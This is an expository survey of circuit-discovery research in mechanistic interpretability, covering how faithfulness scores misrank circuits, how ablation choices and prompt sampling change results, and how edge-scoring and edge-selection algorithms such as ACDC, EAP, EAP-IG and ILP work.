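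Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used ten InterpBench networks to study how well faithfulness ranks circuits. They also used four language-model tasks for which other researchers had published circuits. IOI, Greater-Than (completing a span of years with a later year) and Acronym (predicting an acronym's letters) use GPT-2 small, while Docstring (completing a Python function's documentation) uses a four-layer model. They call the published or built-in circuit for each task its reference circuit.

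InterpBench specifies which nodes belong to each built-in circuit, but Geng and colleagues test circuits edge by edge, so they had to convert the built-in circuits before using them as ground truth. Keeping only the edges in the program's graph lost part of the computation, so they kept every outgoing edge of every node in the circuit. In one network, this increased the number of edges from 30 to 587. They checked that the converted circuits gave the same answers as the originals and excluded a task where the conversion remained unresolved.

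### Two circuits of the same size

The central experiment compares two circuits with equally many parts. Faithfulness is measured here by how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's:

F(C) = −(average KL divergence of the circuit's probabilities from the model's)

KL divergence is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more, so a higher F is better. Geng and colleagues compare F with a more direct measure, Q, the percentage of the circuit's answers on unseen prompts that match the full model's, including its mistakes. (For Greater-Than, Q is the percentage of answers that name a later year.) A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower Q has the higher F. They always compute Q with counterfactual ablation, averaged over three substitute prompts, but compute F separately with counterfactual, mean and zero ablation.

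To keep search algorithms out of the first experiment, they made the candidates by hand. They removed some parts of a reference circuit at random and added equally many from outside it. The edits ranged from one part to 75% of the circuit, with 30 random versions at each level. For most tasks, this gave 180 candidates and 16,110 pairs.

With counterfactual ablation, F misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the candidate pairs in the four language-model tasks, and between 0.7% and 16.3% in the InterpBench tasks. Most of these errors led to only a small loss in Q. The median loss was 1 percentage point in the language-model tasks, and fewer than 1% of all pairs were misranked with a loss of 5 points or more.

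Zero ablation was much worse. It misranked 53.4% of the Greater-Than pairs and about 70% of the pairs in two InterpBench tasks, while random ranking would misrank at most half. In more than a fifth of all pairs, the circuit it wrongly ranked higher was at least 5 points worse. In one InterpBench network, the built-in circuit matched the model on 99.89% of answers, while the 30 candidates with three quarters of its edges replaced matched on 10.78% on average. Under zero ablation, all 30 still scored as more faithful than the built-in circuit.

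That last result shows that, at least for zero ablation, a search that maximised this score would have rejected the right circuit in favour of one that had lost nearly all of the behaviour.

Part of the disagreement, though, comes from what F and Q measure. KL divergence is very large when a circuit is confidently wrong. Suppose the full model gives the right answer a probability of almost 1, so that the divergence on each prompt is about −ln p, where p is the circuit's probability for that answer. Circuit A has p = 0.99 on 99 prompts, but on the hundredth it is so confidently wrong that the divergence is 50. Its average is 0.51. Circuit B is right on 80 prompts with p = 0.7 and wrong on 20 with p = 0.4, for an average of 0.47. By this measure B is more faithful, although it gets 20 answers wrong and A gets one wrong. This is a fault only if one cares about the circuit's answers rather than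 its probabilities.

The problem persisted when Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other scores. Over all fourteen tasks, under counterfactual ablation, the logit difference misranked 6.1% of the candidate pairs and the difference in probabilities misranked 5.2%, compared with 3.7% for KL divergence.

### Circuits found by search

Random edits might produce stranger circuits than a search algorithm would, so the second experiment used circuits from four existing methods. ACDC is the greedy search described earlier, and EAP is the gradient estimate. EAP-IG modifies EAP by averaging gradients over several intermediate points. Edge-SP uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, with a penalty on the number kept. Geng and colleagues ran every method 30 times on each task, with a different random seed and 100 discovery prompts each time. They forced all 1,680 circuits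 to the size of the task's reference circuit, removed duplicates, and compared only circuits that the same method had found for the same task.

For the language-model tasks, the table gives the share of pairs that F misranked and, in parentheses, the average loss in Q among those pairs.

| Method | Counterfactual ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82 points) | 23.1% (2.59 points) | 44.1% (4.07 points) |
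| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10 points) | 46.2% (1.54 points) | 37.6% (1.44 points) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87 points) | 25.2% (1.26 points) | 39.9% (1.40 points) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96 points) | 18.8% (4.25 points) | 42.9% (11.75 points) |

The largest loss, 11.75 percentage points, is for Edge-SP circuits in the language-model tasks when F is computed with zero ablation. This is an average over misranked pairs only, not the loss from following the score on a typical pair. Greater-Than can't have contributed much to it, because the Edge-SP circuits for that task had an average Q of 99.79%, which left little room for them to differ in Q. On Acronym, the Edge-SP circuits had an average Q of 33.12%, compared with 87.67% for the published circuit.

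Most of the pairs misranked under counterfactual ablation were near ties. Each circuit was tested on 100 unseen prompts with three substitutes each, so on a task with one answer per prompt, Q changes in steps of a third of a percentage point. The median loss among misranked pairs was 0.67 points, or two answers out of 300. A fresh set of prompts could easily reverse the order of many of these pairs. Only 36 of the 5,316 pairs were both misranked and at least 5 points apart, compared with 506 (nearly a tenth) under zero ablation.

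Q itself depends on counterfactual ablation. When F uses zeros and Q uses values from other prompts, a misranking shows that two ways of switching off the rest of the network give different rankings of the circuits. Comparing F with Q doesn't test F against the circuit's behaviour inside the intact model, where the rest of the network is also running.

### When the right circuit loses

In a more awkward case from InterpBench, one network's built-in circuit had a Q of 97.78%, while EAP-IG found 30 different circuits of the same size with an average Q of 100.00%. None of these can be the built-in circuit, because they all match the model's answers better than it does.

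Under zero ablation, the built-in circuit had a higher F than any of these 30 EAP-IG circuits. By Geng and colleagues' definition, all 30 comparisons are misrankings because the built-in circuit had the worse behaviour, but anyone who wanted to find the built-in mechanism would call them successes. The same happened with all the EAP-IG circuits in two other networks. These three networks account for 85 of the 132 misrankings between a built-in circuit and an EAP-IG circuit under zero ablation.

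The misranking rate therefore can't be read as the rate of choosing the wrong mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations, where they claim only a failure relative to behaviour. Zero ablation still isn't the better test, because it often ranked badly damaged circuits above the built-in one.

EAP-IG did not necessarily find 30 rival mechanisms. The program's graph for this network has 14 edges, which the conversion expanded to 177. A search with a budget of 177 edges might keep the 14 that matter and use the others for small improvements. Its circuits would then contain the right mechanism plus some extra edges. Edge Pruning has recovered the circuits of compiled networks, which shows that a search can sometimes find the intended edges.

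Behaviour can also be easy to reproduce. In another InterpBench network, candidate circuits missing 75% of the built-in circuit's edges still agreed with the model on 90.19% of answers, compared with 97.33% for the built-in circuit. Since a circuit can evidently reach 90% on that task with very little of the mechanism, a high score on it is weak evidence for any particular set of edges.

### Restoring the missing signals

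Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit keep computing as usual, but they receive unfamiliar inputs from the ablated parts. A circuit may then score well because it tolerates these inputs, while a circuit closer to the model's real computation fails because it relied on the signals that the ablation removed.

They tested this on 100 misranked pairs from the search experiment, half of them from language models. In every pair, the two circuits' Q values differed by at least 0.5 points, and the misranking appeared on both the validation prompts and the unseen ones. They then restored some of the ablated edges to their values in the intact model. They chose these edges at random, in groups that feed the same node, and made up to 50 attempts per pair. A repair counted only if restoring the same set of edges corrected the ranking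 on both sets of prompts.

This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 where the original test used counterfactual ablation. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups, typically the inputs to a single node, was enough. That is fairly direct evidence that the ranking can depend on a few signals from outside the circuit. The high success rate with counterfactual ablation suggests that using values from real prompts doesn't avoid the problem.

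Restoration is weaker evidence about how much of the misranking is due to context distortion. With 50 attempts, a pair whose F values are close has many chances to change order, and success requires only one restoration that works. The restored signals may also carry information about the answer that the circuit couldn't have computed. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and offer restoration as a diagnosis, not as a better faithfulness score.

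When restoring edges repairs a circuit, those edges may only keep the rest of the circuit working under normal conditions, as a power supply does, and a description of the algorithm can leave them out. Or they may carry part of the computation, in which case the original circuit was incomplete and the complete one is less sparse. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

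### Do these results apply to trained language models?

Toy and compiled networks may be unlike the models people want to explain. A compiled network has only the mechanism its author wrote. Nothing in its construction would produce the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, or spread a concept over hundreds of directions. InterpBench's extra training makes the weights look more natural, but it trains the network to keep the circuit it was given. A method that succeeds there may still fail on a network whose training did not prescribe a mechanism.

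The objection weakens Geng and colleagues' main claim less than it seems to, because they found more misranking in the language models. Over all four search methods, F misranked 18.0% of the language-model pairs and 8.7% of the InterpBench pairs under counterfactual ablation. Under zero ablation, it misranked 41.2% of the language-model pairs and 28.9% of the InterpBench pairs. They do not attribute the gap to the kind of network, because the tasks and the candidate circuits also differ. For instance, InterpBench circuits are more often exactly tied, and ties never count as misranked.

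The correct circuits for the language-model tasks are not known. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* states that no established way exists to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers. The published circuits are researchers' best attempts, and they vary in quality. The IOI circuit reproduced 99% of the model's answers in this test, but the Docstring circuit reproduced only 34%, and three of the four search methods found circuits of equal size that did slightly better on average. These tasks can therefore show that faithfulness scores conflict with behaviour in trained models, but not how often the most faithful circuit is the wrong mechanism.

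The logic-gate networks prove only that a trained network can contain several perfect subcircuits. They have just four possible inputs, which constrain a circuit far less than the thousands of sentences one could use to test a language model. More inputs might rule out most of the alternatives. But a language model also has vastly more subcircuits to rule out, and the non-uniqueness theorem gives conditions under which accurate alternatives remain.

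Experiments on trained models suggest that many of the surviving alternatives may be less different than they look. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five openly available Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models copied sequences of tokens, and the circuits were extracted for tokens ranging from rare to common. The circuits had different edges, from which a researcher might have concluded that the models copy rare and common words by separate mechanisms.

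Further tests suggested that the differences between circuits came from the search rather than the words. Edges found only for one frequency band also worked on the others, and a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Internal values from one band could replace those from another without disrupting the computation. Repeating the search within a single band also produced different circuits. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement showed the same pattern.

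If this holds more widely, counting faithful circuits overstates the number of competing explanations, because many of them contain the same mechanism with different extra edges. Edges that recur across searches have some support as part of the mechanism, but an edge that appears in only one circuit may be there by chance, however faithful that circuit is.

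## How far faithfulness scores depend on the test

Researchers usually report a circuit's faithfulness as a single number, but that number depends on the ablation, the prompts and the output measure as well as on the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of language-model circuits and found that no two used the same procedure. They then kept three published circuits fixed and varied the test.

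### One circuit, many scores

A researcher who tests a circuit has to make at least these choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or learned features |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges or paths |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, the value on another prompt, or noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies |
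| Direction | Destroy the signal in a normal run, or restore it in a corrupted run |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it |
| Output measure | Logit difference, probability, accuracy or KL divergence |

Wang and colleagues obtained their 87% for the IOI circuit by replacing nodes with averages at the token positions they had specified. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, the score rose to the median of well over 100% mentioned earlier. Using values from other sentences as replacements gave lower scores than using averages, though for edges this difference wasn't statistically significant. Scores also fell when the test didn't distinguish token positions. Wang and colleagues had averaged over about seven sentences for each template, and the score kept rising as Miller and colleagues added more.

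The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25 / 2.5 = 90%. Dividing first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Dividing first gave substantially higher scores, because a prompt where the full model's logit difference is close to zero can produce a very large percentage.

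The other two circuits were just as sensitive. For the Docstring circuit, respecting the specified token positions lowered the score, the opposite of its effect on IOI. This suggests that the circuit also matters at positions its description leaves out. The third circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When the ablated parts took their values from a prompt about another athlete, its accuracy was 0%, compared with 33% for guessing. The other athlete always played a different sport, so the substituted values favoured a wrong answer. The circuit did far better when the ablated parts took average values instead. The researchers who found this circuit were only trying to locate where the recall happens, so the 0% doesn't refute their findings.

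*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared edge and node tests on its sequence-copying task, using the edges that the search had selected for every range of word frequencies. Keeping only those edges gave accuracies of 12% to 62%, depending on the model. Keeping every edge that leaves the same nodes gave 51% to 99%, and in the largest model the difference was 85 percentage points. The edge test gave the lower score here but the higher one for IOI. Extra edges can carry signals for or against the right answer, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

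Miller and colleagues think some of these choices have a right answer. If a circuit's description specifies edges and token positions, the test should too. But they argue that the replacement value partly defines the task, and they demonstrate this with a compiled network whose mechanism is known. The network reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge from the input to an attention head carries only position information. This information is the same for every string, so replacing the edge's value with its value on another string changes nothing, and the edge appears unnecessary. Replacing the value with zero removes the position information, and the network no longer computes the share correctly.

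The ACDC paper included this edge in the correct circuit, but the three search methods it tested used or approximated counterfactual ablation, so none could recover the full circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the edges that counterfactual ablation requires and adapted two of the methods to work on edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, and the same happened with a second compiled program. A search method can therefore score badly just because the correct circuit was defined using a different ablation.

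### Choosing the least damaging constant

One response is to choose the replacement value by a rule. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, begin by asking how well the model could have done without a given component. They distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion removes information about the prompt, which is what the researcher wants to measure. Spoofing inserts misleading information, for example by making later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one.

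Suppose a head outputs +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the rest, the model adds this value to its output, and we measure the damage by squared error. If we replace the head's value with its value on another random prompt, the output is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, so the average squared error is 2. If we always use 0, the output is off by 1 every time, so the average squared error is 1. Neither replacement contains any information about the current prompt, so the extra error in the first case is due to spoofing.

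Optimal ablation replaces the component's value with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over prompts x

where M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart they are. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average over the constants it might equal, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. In the example above the best constant is also the mean. In a real network the two usually differ, because later layers respond nonlinearly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

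Li and Janson compared the methods on each head and MLP of GPT-2 small, using IOI sentences. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as substituting values from random other prompts, and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, two thirds or more of the damage that these other methods attribute to a typical component is due to spoofing. Optimal ablation also came closest to counterfactual ablation in ranking the components, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation. Unlike counterfactual ablation, it doesn't need a matching sentence for every prompt, which can be hard to construct outside simple tasks. They report that searches using optimal ablation found smaller circuits with lower loss than searches using other ablations.

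Optimal ablation makes the choice of value less arbitrary, but the score still depends on the task because the optimal constant depends on the set of prompts. The constant can't distinguish one prompt from another, but it can supply whatever they all have in common. If 90% of the answers in a test set were "is", a constant that always promoted "is" could achieve 90% accuracy with no circuit. A balanced test set avoids this problem, but in IOI a constant could still lead the model to output a name, as the averages in mean ablation do. Fitting constants for many ablated parts at once also provides many adjustable numbers, which might compensate for a missing piece of the circuit.

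### Variation from prompt to prompt

These tests evaluate a circuit that has already been found, but the search that finds it also depends on the prompts used. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll, and ask how much it would change with another sample.

They began with single edges in GPT-2 small, on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks. For one prompt at a time, they replaced an edge's value with its counterfactual value and recorded the exact change in the output. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. Because the effects were calculated exactly, this variation reflects real differences between prompts rather than measurement error. With EAP's gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

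Averaging over prompts reduces this variation. With 100 independent prompts, the average has an error of about 5% if the standard deviation is half the mean, and about 10% if it equals the mean. An edge with a very high score would stay in the circuit despite such an error. But a search keeps only the edges that score above a cut-off, so small errors can easily add or remove edges that score close to it. If there are many such edges, a large part of the circuit can change.

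To measure this, Méloux and colleagues built 100 new datasets for each task by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and ran EAP-IG on each. The overlap between pairs of circuits averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. GPT-2 small was more stable, with an average overlap of 0.67 on IOI and identical circuits every time on subject-verb agreement. Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model from Meta, averaged only 0.39 on IOI.

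Average overlap was 0.79 with freshly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, compared with 0.56 in the resampling test. This is odd, because fresh datasets should vary at least as much as resampled copies of one dataset. The circuits also differed in quality. On IOI, Llama-3.2-1B's circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the resampling test but only 15% in the test with fresh datasets. Something other than prompt sampling probably differed between the two tests, so sampling may matter less than the 0.56 suggests.

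Many of the circuits were also tiny. Méloux and colleagues compared seven search settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model and found circuits with between 3 and 33 edges. If two six-edge circuits differ in a single edge, they share five of their seven distinct edges, an overlap of 0.71. The lowest overlap on IOI was 0.071, between circuits of nine and six edges that had one edge in common. Each of the seven IOI circuits gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. The low overlaps show that the search is unstable, but they don't show that the model has several good explanations, because the circuits are so unfaithful.

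A broader comparison on GPT-2 small showed more consistency. Across 330 Greater-Than circuits found with different data and settings, only 464 of the graph's 32,491 edges appeared. The most common edge, from MLP 10 to the output, was in 91.5% of the circuits, and the fiftieth most common was in 49.4%. The searches therefore selected from the same 1.4% of the graph's edges, but kept different subsets of them.

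Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-uniqueness. A larger sample would reduce the instability that comes from having too few prompts, but it would not help if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. GPT-2 small's circuits would meet this threshold for subject-verb agreement but not for IOI.

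### Do different circuits do the same job?

Low overlap between circuits matters less if they contain the same mechanism. Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether they do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits for rare and common words had different edges but computed the same thing, a mismatch it called phantom specialisation. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports that the circuits in his study were not interchangeable, and presents this as an answer to the phantom specialisation result.

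| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying a sequence, with a smaller test on subject-verb agreement | IOI |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Seven choices in the analysis |
| Main search method | ACDC | Gradient-based methods |
| Circuits compared | 75 in the main study | 7,561 |
| Test of equivalence | Performance on other word frequencies, and swapping internal values | Whether two circuits are right on the same prompts |

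The copying study gives direct evidence that its circuits are equivalent. It started with the core of edges that the search had selected at every word frequency, then added the edges selected at only one frequency. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points at that frequency and by 73 points at the others. The added edges were therefore useful but not specialised to one frequency. The larger core described earlier, which most frequencies share, worked almost as well without them. We would expect these results if the edges provide alternative routes for the same signal, as the inputs to an OR gate do.

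Repeated searches at one word frequency gave a similar result. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three searches, yet each circuit performed about as well on another search's prompts as on those used to find it. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In the six models where direct ablation confirmed that the two rules used different parts, the tests found differences in both structure and function.

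Mahale varied much more of the analysis. He tested combinations of search objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, evaluation metric, size threshold, prompt wording and random seed, using only options from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. Half of all pairs of these circuits shared 4% of their edges or less.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. Each statement gave the circuit's size class and the layers that dominated it (early, middle or late). Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the second most common attributed it to the late layers. Standardising the metric, the most influential of the seven choices, only reduced the disagreement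 to 59.4%.

Much of the disagreement is about circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and all the circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1% of pairs. The remaining disagreement is about where in the model the behaviour is located, which is a serious problem for anyone who has to rely on a single circuit.

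The claim that the circuits aren't interchangeable rests on Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more often two circuits are both right or both wrong than they would be if their errors were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means they always match in this way, and 0 means they match no more often than chance. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so he concludes that they are functionally uncorrelated.

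That conclusion is too strong. Suppose two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 0.95² = 90.25% of prompts and both are wrong on 0.05² = 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%, yet their kappa is 0. They could contain the same mechanism and fail on different prompts because the ablation disturbs them in different ways. We can infer from a kappa near 0 that the circuits' errors are roughly unrelated, but not how the circuits get the other prompts right.

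By the same arithmetic, the copying circuits might also have a low kappa. Their average accuracy in the four larger Pythia models ranged from 88% to 96%. At those accuracies, circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts, which is close to the reported 78% to 93%. The published ranges are too coarse to calculate a kappa for each model, but the two studies may not differ on this measure.

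The copying study and Mahale's study differ in which circuits they include. In the four larger models, every circuit in the copying study recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale included circuits regardless of accuracy, and about a third of them had only 10 edges. Circuits of that size were right 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between two names. No one claims that circuits unable to do the task are equivalent to those that can.

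The results are therefore compatible. The copying study shows that a search with fixed settings can find different circuits that share a mechanism. Mahale shows that different settings change what a researcher would report, but he did not swap internal values between circuits or test whether one circuit's edges could replace another's. Running these tests on the accurate circuits in his collection would address the disagreement more directly than kappa does. The copying study also gives a reason to expect some failures. When its researchers replaced ACDC with EAP-IG at the same circuit size, the circuits for models above 160 million parameters recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, versus 79% to 99% with ACDC.

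### Circuits for variants of one task

The choice of task may also explain part of the contrast. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. An IOI variant might mention three people instead of two. For each variant, they found a circuit with EAP-IG, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured its faithfulness on other variants. They used GPT-2 small and two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

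They counted a transfer as a failure if a circuit scored lower on a variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise could explain. Results for the 136 pairs of variants were as follows:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
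| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Sequence completion, where every pair transferred both ways, is closely related to the copying task behind the phantom specialisation result. IOI, which Mahale studied, had the most pairs that failed to transfer in either direction. A model may well use one mechanism for copying and several for IOI. If so, we could not use either 2026 study's results to predict what would happen on the other's task.

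The drops in faithfulness could be large. In the entity binding task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. In the Qwen model, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60% to 76% of their edges, but those for the first and eighth positions shared 41%. This gradual change fits partly shared mechanisms better than two entirely separate ones.

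Failure in only one direction is harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues note that one variant's mechanism may contain the other's, or the two may overlap. The copying study found a similar asymmetry but no separate mechanisms. In its largest model, circuits for rare words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. The study attributed this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. Rai and colleagues gave every circuit the same share of edges, so size can't explain their failures in the same way, but that share may still be too small for a harder variant. All such failures must disappear as the circuits grow towards the full graph, where they become identical. A failure at 5% of edges therefore shows that the variants rank their edges differently, but further tests are needed to show that they use different mechanisms.

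Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit can score high on faithfulness even when it combines two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and an entity-binding circuit had 0.12 on addition. They then ran the search on an equal mixture of both tasks. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, where the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

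To avoid this, they propose grouping prompts that have similar attribution scores before the search, then finding a separate circuit for each group. They present the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, which researchers still have to test.

### Random circuits of the same size

Because a score depends so much on the test, a researcher may prefer to compare a circuit with others tested in the same way, commonly random circuits with the same number of edges. If random circuits typically score 0.6 for faithfulness under a lenient ablation, then a score of 0.6 under that ablation is no evidence for the circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues developed formal hypothesis tests for circuits in 2024.

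*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random ones, and every circuit beat all 100. Assuming no ties, a randomly drawn circuit would have a 1 in 101 chance of doing so. The result rules out that any set of about as many edges would have worked.

However, random circuits are easy to beat. The circuits in the largest Pythia model kept about 2.8% of the edges. A random circuit of that size has a 0.028³ chance, or about 1 in 46,000, of including any particular chain of three edges. Copying requires at least a three-edge chain, because one head has to pass information from the input to another head, which passes it to the output. Most random circuits fail because they have no working route from input to output. A candidate with such a route can beat them even if it contains many unnecessary edges or omits most of the mechanism.

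A harder test compares selected edges with random ones when they are added to a circuit that already has working routes. In the copying study, adding random edges to the shared core raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points, while adding the same number of edges that the search had selected at a single word frequency raised it by 12 to 76 points. The selected edges were therefore useful, even though another search would probably have selected different ones.

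Comparison with random circuits also becomes uninformative for some questions as circuits grow. In Mahale's study, random circuits with 1,000 edges or more touched every head and MLP in GPT-2 small, so they all produced the same statement about the model. Random circuits therefore looked more consistent than those found by search when size was ignored. At equal sizes, the circuits found by search were more consistent, with statements differing in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits.

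If a circuit beats random circuits, the search has found something about the model, but the circuit may not be complete or unique. All 75 copying circuits passed this test, including pairs that shared well under half of their edges, so passing is no reason to prefer one of them over the others. Stricter tests require a circuit to be both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that many published circuits fail them.

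## Benchmark comparisons of edge-selection algorithms

Which circuit is found depends on the search algorithm as well as the test. In the study of sequence copying, for example, ACDC's circuits recovered far more of the larger models' accuracy than EAP-IG circuits of the same size. Arad and colleagues split the search into two stages, which helps show where such gaps come from. An algorithm first scores every edge and then selects a set of edges to form the circuit. A bad circuit can result from inaccurate scores or from a poor selection method.

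### Scoring edges

The most direct score is an edge's exact effect, which is how much the output changes when counterfactual ablation replaces that edge's value and leaves all other edges intact. The replacement is the edge's value on a corrupted version of the original, or clean, prompt. For example, the clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted one "The key on the cabinet". This exact patching takes one run of the model per edge, or more than 32,000 runs for GPT-2 small.

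ACDC, the greedy search that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, also patches one edge at a time but decides whether to keep each edge right after scoring it. It works backwards from the output and removes an edge if patching it raises the KL divergence from the full model's output by less than a threshold τ, so a larger τ gives a smaller circuit.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once:

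score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ∇L

Here z is node u's output on the clean prompt and z′ is its output on the corrupted one. L is a loss, usually the negated logit difference, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to node v's input on the clean prompt. The gradient is the rate at which L changes with that input, so multiplying it by the actual change, z′ − z, estimates the effect of patching. The estimate would be exact if L were linear in that input. Scoring the whole graph takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for every node.

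EAP's estimate fails when the slope at the clean prompt differs from the average slope between the clean and corrupted prompts. Suppose the logit difference equals min(z, 1), where the edge's value z is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the edge lowers the logit difference from 1 to 0, but EAP gives this important edge a score of zero because the slope at z = 3 is zero.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a method from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, averages the gradient over m blends of the two prompts:

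score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ ∇L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), with k running from 1 to m

where x and x′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the vectors that represent their tokens at the model's input. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. If z changes in proportion to the blend, its five values in the example are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first and 0 at the others, for an average of 0.2. The estimated effect is then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The true effect is 1, and with more steps the estimate approaches it.

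Blending also lets researchers use KL divergence from the full model as the loss. On the clean prompt, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and EAP would give every edge a score of zero.

It is less clear that EAP-IG works because its estimates are accurate. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the exact effects on every task, with correlations above 0.8. But EAP's ranking of the whole graph matched the exact ranking better, and EAP-IG's ranking generally matched better only among roughly the top 50 edges. A simpler method, which averages the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts and skips the blends, did about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks. In the example above, it would estimate an effect of 1.5, which is wrong but not zero. Most of the benefit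 seems to come from no longer missing a few critical edges.

### Selecting edges

The simplest selection rule keeps the n edges with the highest scores, but these edges may not connect. For example, if a network has one route from input to output through node A and another through node B, the two highest-scoring edges may be on different routes, leaving both routes incomplete in a two-edge circuit.

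| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| Input → A | 2 |
| A → output | 5 |
| Input → B | 9 |
| B → output | 1 |

The top two edges are input → B and A → output. Node B then has no outgoing edge, and node A receives only corrupted input, so the circuit carries no information from the clean prompt to the output. Researchers usually prune such nodes, which here leaves an empty circuit.

Hanna and colleagues avoid many of these dead ends by growing the circuit from the output:

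1. Start with a circuit that contains only the output node.
2. List every unused edge that leads into a node already in the circuit.
3. Add the edge with the largest absolute score, along with the node it comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has n edges.

In the example, this greedy method first adds A → output, because 5 is more than 1, and then input → A, because 2 is more than 1. The circuit now works and has a total score of 7. Every node the greedy method adds leads to the output, but some may have no connection from the input, so the result may still need pruning.

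The greedy method can't take a weak edge in order to reach a strong one behind it. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, therefore choose all the edges together by integer linear programming (ILP). Let a(e) be the score of edge e, and let x(e) be 1 if the circuit keeps the edge and 0 if not. The program solves

maximise Σ a(e) x(e), subject to Σ x(e) ≤ n

Further constraints allow an edge to be kept only if both of its nodes are in the circuit. Every kept node except the input must also have an incoming edge, and every kept node except the output must have an outgoing edge, so each kept node lies on a path from input to output. In the example, the ILP solution is the route through B, with a total score of 10.

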